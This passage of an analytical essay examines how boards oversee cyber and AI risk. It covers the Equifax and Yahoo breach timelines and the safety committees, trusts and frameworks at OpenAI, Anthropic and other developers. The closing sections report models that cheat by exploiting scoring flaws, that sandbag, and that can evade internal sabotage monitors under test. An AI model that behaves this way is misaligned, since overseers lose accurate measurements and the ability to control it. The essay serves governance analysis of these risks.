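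A board can reduce such gaps by assigning its committees events to review as well as subjects. For example, it can require every large acquisition to go to the cyber committee before the board votes, so that the review doesn't depend on someone noticing that the deal involves cyber risk. Putting a director on both committees also helps, although that director then has even less time for each.

### Equifax and Yahoo

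Two well-known breaches show how far a warning can travel inside a company without reaching directors.

Equifax is a credit reporting company that holds financial information about much of the American population. In September 2017 it announced a breach affecting 143 million people, a number that later grew to 148 million, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. The trouble began in March, when the company learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software it used for some of its websites, but did not patch every affected system. Nextgov's *'Culture of cybersecurity complacency' blamed for 2017 Equifax hack* (2018) reports that Graeme Payne, a senior technology executive, received notice of the flaw and failed to alert others.

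Before the breach, Equifax's security team scanned for vulnerable systems but failed to detect them. A board slide on patching based on that scan would have wrongly shown directors that no systems were vulnerable. The attackers got in during mid-May and had access for 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). They went unnoticed partly because a device meant to inspect network traffic had stopped working 19 months earlier, when its security certificate expired. Staff renewed the certificate on July 29 and immediately saw suspicious traffic.

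The chief executive, Richard Smith, later told Congress that he heard about the suspicious activity on July 31. By August 15 he knew that the attackers had probably stolen personal data. He told the lead director on August 22 and the full board on August 24 and 25, almost four weeks after staff found the intrusion.

News of the breach also reached executives slowly. Four of them, including the chief financial officer, sold shares in the first days of August. A special committee of directors investigated and concluded that none of the four had known about the breach when they traded. *Examining the Equifax Data Breach* (2017), from the House Financial Services Committee, reprints the special committee's report.

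Yahoo's delay was much longer, at nearly two years. Hackers associated with Russia broke into its systems in late 2014, and by December the security team had found that the hackers had taken data on at least 108 million users. The number eventually passed 500 million, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Brings First Enforcement Action Against a Public Company*. The SEC said the security team called the stolen data the company's "crown jewels" and told members of senior management and the legal department within days. Those managers and lawyers failed to investigate properly or to consider adequately whether investors needed to know. Yahoo announced the breach in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, and later paid a $35 million penalty.

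It is less clear what Yahoo's directors knew about the 2014 breach. An independent committee of the board investigated, and the company published its findings in March 2017. The committee concluded that nobody had adequately informed the board or its audit committee of the breach's full severity and risks. Directors may still have heard something about it, but the published findings give no date.

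| | Equifax | Yahoo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security staff knew of the breach | July 29, 2017 | By December 2014 |
| Senior executives knew | July 31, when the chief executive heard of suspicious activity | Within days of the security team's finding |
| Directors knew | August 22 (lead director), August 24–25 (full board) | No confirmed date, and never adequately informed, according to the board's own inquiry |
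| The public knew | September 7, 2017 | September 2016 |

The three-week delay kept Equifax's directors from asking whether the company was ready to answer questions from more than 100 million worried people. It also meant that the chief executive alone controlled when they could start deciding whether they still trusted him. Management could argue that the delay did little harm, since staff had taken the affected website offline by July 30 and the directors could hardly have sped up the investigation into what the attackers had taken.

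The SEC's incident rule did not exist yet, but it might have brought the news to Equifax's board sooner. Smith's senior team received a detailed briefing on August 17. If Equifax had judged the breach material that day, the rule's four-business-day deadline would have expired on August 23, a day before the full board began to hear about it. Few executives would let directors learn of a serious breach from a public filing, so a deadline for telling investors is in effect a deadline for telling the board. The rule would have helped less at Yahoo, where executives did not properly consider disclosure. It forbids unreasonable delay in deciding whether an incident is material, but nobody outside management can notice a delay without knowing about the incident.

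### How the record bears on management's reports and independent sources

Regular cyber reports partly support the case for relying on management. Large companies produce them routinely, and directors learn about real weaknesses from them, as Marriott's directors did. The SEC also built its rules around these reports without requiring specialist directors.

Routine reporting failed at Equifax and Yahoo. Employees at both companies recognised a serious breach, but the news went to senior executives and did not reach the board for three weeks at Equifax and perhaps two years at Yahoo. A quarterly report can't fix this, because the people who prepare it are the ones who haven't passed on the news. A rule about what managers must report therefore also needs a named director to receive the news and a deadline of a day or two, even if executives are still investigating. The deadline should run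 from when staff find the problem. If it runs from when someone decides that the problem is serious, an optimistic executive can delay the report indefinitely.

Yahoo is a stronger example for people who want directors to have their own sources of information. Its security team understood the breach in December 2014, so a chief information security officer with a standing right to call the audit committee's chair might have told directors that month. Hiring outsiders would not have been enough, because nobody told the company's outside auditors about the breach (SEC Actions, *SEC Penalizes Yahoo $35 Million For Massive, Undisclosed Cyber Theft*).

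At Equifax the same right would have saved about three weeks, but directors still would not have learned of the intruders between May and July, because nobody at the company knew they were there. Only someone who tested the defences could have helped, perhaps by checking whether the scanner recognised the Struts flaw or whether the traffic monitor was on. Directors of an AI developer likewise need both a direct line to safety staff and someone to check the tests.

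This evidence comes from a skewed sample. Outsiders know what happened inside Equifax and Yahoo because the breaches were enormous and led to official investigations. When a CISO warns the board early and the company fixes the problem, there is usually no scandal or published timeline, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often management's reports work.

The surveys can't fill the gap because they only count the committees that companies name. They don't cover how long a committee spent on cyber risk, what was on the slides, or whether a director's question ever changed a decision. Answering those questions would require comparing actual board reports with what the security teams knew on the same dates, both at companies that suffered breaches and at companies that didn't. For AI, the surveys lack even basic counts for the relevant companies, because they don't separate the few that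 train frontier models from the thousands that use them.

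## How AI developers divide safety oversight

OpenAI has given a committee of directors explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic also has a safety committee, but its main safeguard is a trust that chooses most of its directors. The published safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI give directors little or no defined role, although their boards may do more than the frameworks describe.

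### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, about six months after the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal. At first the committee could only advise. It began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, after which it was to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee also included five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of security.

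Six of the committee's nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. This helped the review in some ways, because the employees knew how the processes worked in practice. But an employee who thought that Altman was rushing a launch would have had to tell the committee so in front of him.

After the review, in September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board oversight committee. Zico Kolter became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee.

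The new committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI dealt with safety concerns. That wording doesn't make clear whether either body could order a delay alone or both had to agree. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen if they disagreed.

The committee would also approve a new safety framework with defined criteria for a successful launch. This power gets less attention but may be just as useful, because directors can approve strict criteria before anyone knows which model will fail them. That is harder once a model is ready, when customers are waiting for it and each extra week of testing has an obvious cost.

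### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining commitments from OpenAI. The central commitment, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), was that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.

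*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the SSC, which now belongs to the Foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Directors can therefore stop a model without showing that anyone broke the safety framework. They could act because they thought the tests were poor, or because the model posed a danger that the framework didn't cover.

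Stokel-Walker describes the committee's power to halt as applying to releases. To restrict internal deployment, the committee would probably have to use its power to change safety procedures.

The agreements also let the committee's chair, Kolter, attend all meetings of the company's board as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, while the other three committee members sat on both when O'Brien wrote in November 2025.

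Kolter has a right to see the papers for the company's board, but they won't show him a failed test if management leaves it out. The Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, goes further. It lets the committee review decisions and require "reports and information from OpenAI Leadership", and it lets the board reverse a decision.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The source of those powers still matters. In 2024 they rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which the board could presumably have reversed. After October 2025, weakening the committee would have meant breaking a commitment to state officials.

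The Foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the company. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano to its own board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so at least two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, as Stokel-Walker explains. Neither board normally makes that decision, but the committee's power matters when its members think the decision is wrong.

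### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, the strongest outside influence on management is the power to choose directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of the board's seven members. According to Anthropic, directors appointed by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and Anthropic originally said that they would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, Anthropic said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with the company". The trust also includes the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs,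 as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports.

Investors have no say in who becomes a trustee, which protects the trust from commercial pressure, but almost nobody else outside Anthropic has a say either. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character.

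The trustees can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit. If they objected to a release, they would normally have to persuade the directors to stop it. If that failed, they could replace some of the directors, but the new board would then have to overrule Amodei, which is a slow process when a launch may be days away.

When Anthropic first described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it said it expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range issues, not day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they would make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks. The trustees also advise the board and management, so they may have some influence before a disagreement becomes serious.

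The trust's majority is narrow, and its side would lose a vote if one of its four directors sided with the other three. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one seat has additional approval requirements under the company's proposed charter. If that seat is one of the trust's four, the trust can fill only three seats entirely on its own.

### The founders' votes

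The founders hold most of the remaining voting power through a company called Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of the seven founders could therefore outvote all public investors combined.

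Anthropic says in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have sometimes approached safety differently from other developers. Their votes protect the company from investors who might want to replace cautious directors with people who would release models faster.

The drawback is that the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to oversee. Their votes protect Anthropic's mission if the founders are as cautious as they say, but investors can't outvote them if competition changes their judgment. The board would then depend on the trust's four directors to resist them.

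The trust can also be changed without its consent. The original rules let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders do this, because Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders are to receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Stokel-Walker describes the whole structure as very hard to change because so many parties have to agree. Both could be right, since outsiders would have little chance of changing the trust, but founders and employees acting together might manage it.

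Ordinary investors would also struggle to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the voting power of the eligible shares for at least a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's expected valuation, the stake would be worth many tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but the founders might be the people an investor wanted to sue.

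KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of seats up for election at a time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

### What Anthropic's board can stop

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that its board had a safety and risk committee. Its two members at the time were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to Sharma, the filing describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security. Investors can't tell from that description whether the committee can order another test or block a launch.

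Even the full board's authority over an individual release is unclear. Under Delaware law the directors could overrule the chief executive, but management may not have to ask them first. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a question.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the most specific rules. Anthropic assesses a model's dangers and its own plans in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decide whether both are adequate.

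The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the same risk, so its own model adds relatively little. Both the board and the LTBT must then explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Asking directors and trustees for separate approval to release a model is a good way to keep competition from lowering safety standards. Suppose Anthropic has built a model that can find serious software flaws, its safeguards don't fully prevent misuse, and a competitor already sells a model with the same ability. Managers might reasonably say that holding the model back would do little for public safety and would lose the company customers. Every developer could make that argument about every other, and standards could fall across the industry.

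However, someone has to decide whether the Risk Report "relies heavily" on the comparison. If management concludes that the safeguards are adequate on their own, the exception doesn't apply and the executives can decide alone. The safety and risk committee could check that judgment by reading every draft Risk Report and asking whether its conclusion would hold without the comparison.

### What twelve developers promised

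In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the broadest comparison, which covers twelve frameworks from the companies that kept a promise to publish them after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

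Two of the criteria concern oversight of management. One is whether a board committee oversees risk, and the other is whether there is an oversight body besides the board.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board committee | Body beyond the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |
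| NVIDIA | 23% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% or less | 0% |

Naver, a South Korean technology company, did well on board oversight because under its framework the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions. But the framework scored 10% across all four areas of the study, the second-lowest total. A board may have final authority and still have little information to base its decisions on if the company promises few useful tests.

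A company may call a committee of managers a "board". The framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, created a "Frontier AI Governance Board" whose members include the general counsel and the head of technology risk. The study counted this as a management committee and gave G42 90% for having one. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped write G42's framework.

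The scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so OpenAI got 0% for having an oversight body beyond the board even though a nonprofit controlled the company. A board might also oversee AI safety under a committee charter that the developer's framework never mentions.

Whether a framework includes the board's role still matters. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If the framework says that a board committee must review a dangerous model, skipping the review might count as a violation, although the law is unclear about exactly what counts. The fine would be tiny for a company of this size, but the violation could embarrass the company and give stockholders evidence that it had broken the law.

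### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies all scored 10% or less for oversight by a board committee, but their frameworks assign responsibility to managers in different ways.

Microsoft's framework was the clearest about who is responsible for the risk. It delegates authority to designated senior executives and is subject to the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit. The study gave it 75% for naming responsible executives. This tells directors whom to question, but it doesn't ensure that anyone brings a dangerous finding to the board.

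Google DeepMind's framework says that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to it, but doesn't identify those bodies or say how much power they have. Meta's framework mentions a specific leadership team and scored 75% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Readers of either framework can learn something about how management decides, but little about when directors would hear of the decision.

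xAI scored 10% for its decision procedures and 0% for regular risk reports to senior managers or the board. Its framework also promised that it would share evaluation results, yet the company released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Even if xAI's directors had been reading the framework closely, they couldn't have assumed that the company was following it.

### What has changed since the study

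Anthropic's scores are out of date. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of its policy, which required board approval and reports to the board on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also sent reports to the trust and consulted it on changes. The researchers found no designated risk committee. Anthropic released a new version of the policy in February 2026 and disclosed its safety and risk committee that October, so it would probably score more than 25% for board oversight now.

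The White House accord's promise of an independent board committee could also change arrangements at Google, Meta and xAI. Each could create a new committee or use an existing one, such as its audit committee. Microsoft did not sign the accord.

The current arrangements look like this:

| Company | Who oversees safety | Who chooses them | What they may demand | What they may stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
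| OpenAI | The SSC, with Kolter and three other directors as of late 2025 | The Foundation's board | Reports from leadership and changes to safety procedures | Any model release |
| Anthropic | The full board, with a two-member safety and risk committee | The LTBT elects four directors, and stockholders, led by the founders, elect three | Explicit approval of certain Risk Reports | Plans that depend heavily on other developers' risks; no other explicit release veto that Frazier has seen |
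| Anthropic | The LTBT | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Notice of certain major corporate actions, and approval of the same Risk Reports | The same plans, and it can remove four directors |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies | The framework doesn't say | Review of changes to the framework | No clear board power in the framework |
| Meta | A leadership team | Management | No clear board right in the framework | No clear board power in the framework |
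| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, with internal audit | Management | No clear board right in the framework | No clear board power in the framework |
| xAI | Managers, with only partly defined roles | Management | No clear board right in the framework | No clear board power in the framework |

### Directors with two jobs

OpenAI's committee has the strongest written powers of any in the table, but three of its four members also sit on the board of the company it may have to restrain. They could approve a budget that depends on launching a model in the spring, then have to decide as committee members whether to delay that model.

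Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 agreements were stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that when directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The overlap between the boards also has advantages. Directors who attend both know what the company has promised its customers and when management plans to launch. If they decide to delay a launch, they can explain the decision to the company's board themselves. Directors who sat only on the Foundation's board might be more independent but might hear about a launch too late.

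Kolter can't halt a release by himself. If all four members attend and the committee follows the usual majority rule, he needs two more votes, both from directors who sit on the company's board. The agreements therefore protect his independence much better than the committee's.

When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Without its own staff, the committee would need the company's employees to explain the tests it was questioning.

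Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates the company's directors. Nominating committees often also recommend who should sit on a board's other committees. If Anthropic's does, an executive has some influence over who oversees model safety. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits this influence, since it elects a majority of the board and could insist on directors whom management hadn't suggested.

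### A committee of two

A committee of two directors can meet at short notice and speak frankly. Neither member of Anthropic's committee is an executive, which makes it more independent than OpenAI's was in May 2024.

Under the usual majority rules, the two-member committee can act only if both members attend and agree. If Narasimhan wanted more tests and Liddell didn't, the committee couldn't ask for them. Narasimhan would have to take the matter to the full board, where he would need three more votes.

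A third member would make disagreements easier to settle and let the committee meet when one person was travelling. The board could also give either member the right to demand information or call in an outside evaluator without the other's agreement. A director could then pursue concerns despite a tied vote, but could not use this right to stop a launch.

### Paying for a delay

Directors may hesitate to use a power if they think it will badly damage the company. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to work out what a 90-day delay would cost, covering computing bills, promises to customers, cash and executives' pay. He also wants anyone who overrides a safety pause to record the reasons before the release.

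According to Mowshowitz's account of the filing, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It could almost certainly survive a three-month delay to one model, but it needs to grow fast to meet those commitments, and as a listed company it will have to explain disappointing results to investors.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she points to competition from open Chinese models that answer requests more cautious models refuse. Such competition puts pressure on directors as well as managers, because if they held back a model, customers could get something similar elsewhere.

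### Whether a committee has stopped a release

In late 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds milder than the power to halt releases described in California's memorandum.

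The delay to GPT-6 Astra in 2026 doesn't show what role the committee played, because OpenAI's two posts about the model's safety that September didn't mention the board. The committee may have asked for the delay, approved management's plan or only heard about it.

A committee that never formally halts a model could still have influence. If managers know that Kolter will ask about a particular weakness, they may fix it before the meeting, leaving the committee no reason to halt the model. But outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that simply approves everything. Calvin said in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could remain words on paper. He said nobody yet knew which.

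There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Announcing that directors had delayed a model because of a weak safeguard could show attackers where to look. But the SSC could publish, a year later, how many times it had asked for more tests, required changes or delayed a release. Those numbers would help attackers very little, and they would let outsiders see whether the committee uses its powers.

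## What directors are shown about a model's capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two reports that staff prepare when a model may be dangerous, but doesn't commit the company to giving directors either one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to giving its directors a full report and the internal criticism of it, though normally only after the chief executive has approved the report. A committee that can halt a release is unlikely to do so if nobody has told it about the model's weaknesses.

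### From test results to OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes two kinds of test. Every model it covers goes through automated tests. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies and outside evaluations. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals.

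Staff send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the automated results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and any notable gaps in the information. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

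OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group isn't independent of the person it advises. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also act without the group, which can't "filibuster". OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but doesn't promise to record how many members disagreed.

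The SSC receives "visibility into processes", which could mean a copy of every Capabilities Report or a slide showing who approves what. The committee can demand more, but it has to ask. The framework is more specific about ordinary employees, who may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI could easily send the SSC both reports on the day they reach the Safety Advisory Group, since the documents already exist.

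OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties requires staff to write down why they consider a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. A part-time director could use those conditions as a list of things to watch, but OpenAI doesn't promise to send this written reasoning to the SSC either. It does promise to present material changes to the framework itself to the SSC and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary whose board oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law.

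It is also unclear whether directors approve the main framework, as OpenAI promised in 2024 they would. In the April 2025 version, proposed changes go through the Safety Advisory Group to leadership, with no mention of approval by directors. The SSC may still approve changes, but the document doesn't require it to.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic used a Capability Report to assess whether a model had reached a threshold and a Safeguards Report to assess whether its protections were good enough. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. A director could therefore ask whether a model had reached a threshold and, if so, whether the required protections were in place.

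The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It replaces the two reports with a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some of its internal ones. It describes test results, safeguards and remaining risks, and explains whether the benefits justify those risks. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report.

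The report gives directors a broader picture because Anthropic has to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models already create much of the same danger. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, the company can use the report to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. But directors have to judge whether the benefits justify going ahead, which is harder than checking whether a model has the safeguards that a threshold requires.

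The report's route to the board has four steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the comments, and decide whether the assessment and the company's plans are adequate.
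4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

Sending directors the internal feedback is an advantage over OpenAI's published procedure. If a researcher wrote that a test was too easy, directors should be able to read the objection and ask what happened to it. But the policy doesn't specify whether they get the original comments or a summary, and they receive the feedback after executives have already decided. Directors have a say before the decision only under the exception for reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors' models.

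Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. This would make it harder for managers to give directors a misleading report, because many of the people who know the test results would see the same text. Directors also receive quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy, including allegations that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. Staff must be able to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director.

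The trust has more power than the board over outside reviews. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trustees request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. The company needs the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board. The policy doesn't give directors the right to request a review, although the board could presumably order one under its general authority over the company.

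A review is required only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each make that judgment about the omissions. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. GovAI calls this a very high bar, and a model could be dangerous long before reaching it.

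Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue. They receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so directors could wait up to 37 days for an independent opinion. Anthropic says it will try to complete these reviews before the board and trust consider the report, which would make the reviews much more useful for a decision.

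Google's procedure is harder to follow from outside because its framework doesn't name the governance bodies that review changes. Readers can't tell whether any of them includes a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers and found that they often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve also scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, so a director may read that a risk is "acceptable" without learning what level would be too high.

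### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Both tests leave room for judgment. Besides breaking out of a hardened browser, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user account, as OpenAI reported on September 1. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark. A director could have asked how staff drew a conclusion about "many" systems from these results. If staff were wrong about Astra, they erred on the side of caution. The question would be more urgent for a model they had placed just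 below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, described evaluations from the previous few days and said the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If directors heard this conclusion before the public did, they had only hours to consider it, though staff may have warned them while the tests were under way.

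OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On September 1 it designated Astra as Critical under "our Preparedness Framework", without mentioning a new version. Revising the framework then made sense, because staff had learned things its original writers couldn't have known. But management could have been tempted to write rules that its nearly finished model would pass. An independent committee would be well placed to check for that.

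Very little is public about what the directors did. The SSC could have demanded the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and under the 2024 arrangements leadership should have briefed it anyway. On September 1, research vice president Amelia Glaese briefed reporters on the Critical finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI didn't disclose in its September posts about Astra whether or when directors received a similar briefing.

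The company had been more open about o1, which it released in September 2024. It said then that the SSC had reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. A similar statement about Astra would have confirmed that directors saw some results, but it wouldn't have shown whether they saw them in time to object.

The most important judgment for directors to question was that Astra's safeguards were strong enough for release. In the cyberattack tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, so 8.5% got past the model's own refusals. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers that check for abuse and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.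 Directors would therefore learn more from how often an attacker got past all of these safeguards together, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability to complete long tasks. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task, then looks at how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

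In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model might cheat, for example, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds four times without cheating, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator leaves out the attempts that involved cheating.

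Small changes in a model's success rate can change its time horizon greatly. An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If a model's success rate fell by five percentage points each time task length doubled, raising the rate by about 23 points at every length would produce that increase.

Suppose a board paper says only that "METR puts the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours." This is accurate but misleading. The decimal point makes the estimate look precise, and a director wouldn't know that another reasonable way of scoring gives over 270 hours, about 24 times as high. Reporting the higher figure instead would be just as misleading, because it would credit the model with work it didn't do. Choosing 71 hours because it lies in between wouldn't solve the problem.

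None of these lines mentions the cheating, which may matter more to directors than the time horizon. A model that cheats on hard tasks in testing could do the same at work and tell its users it had finished. Cheating also makes the model's abilities harder to measure, because an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

A better entry might read as follows, with everything after the first two sentences invented for illustration:

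> The model cheated in some attempts, so METR's estimate of its time horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how those attempts are scored. We don't know how well it would do if it couldn't cheat. Our rules require stronger isolation above 40 hours, so whether this model needs it depends on the scoring. Management proposes to apply the stronger isolation. One member of the safety team thinks this is still inadequate. Her note is attached, along with three examples of the cheating.

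Directors can read this in less than a minute. It gives the range and the reason for it, connects the uncertainty to a decision, and shows that someone disagrees. They can ask why she disagrees, or who chose the 40-hour limit, without knowing how to calculate a time horizon.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a complete and honest report can mislead directors if the model detected that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. It could hide a dangerous ability by underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well during a safety test and then misbehave in ordinary use.

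Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Astra could underperform without being detected when told to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra could deceive its testers but not that it had chosen to.

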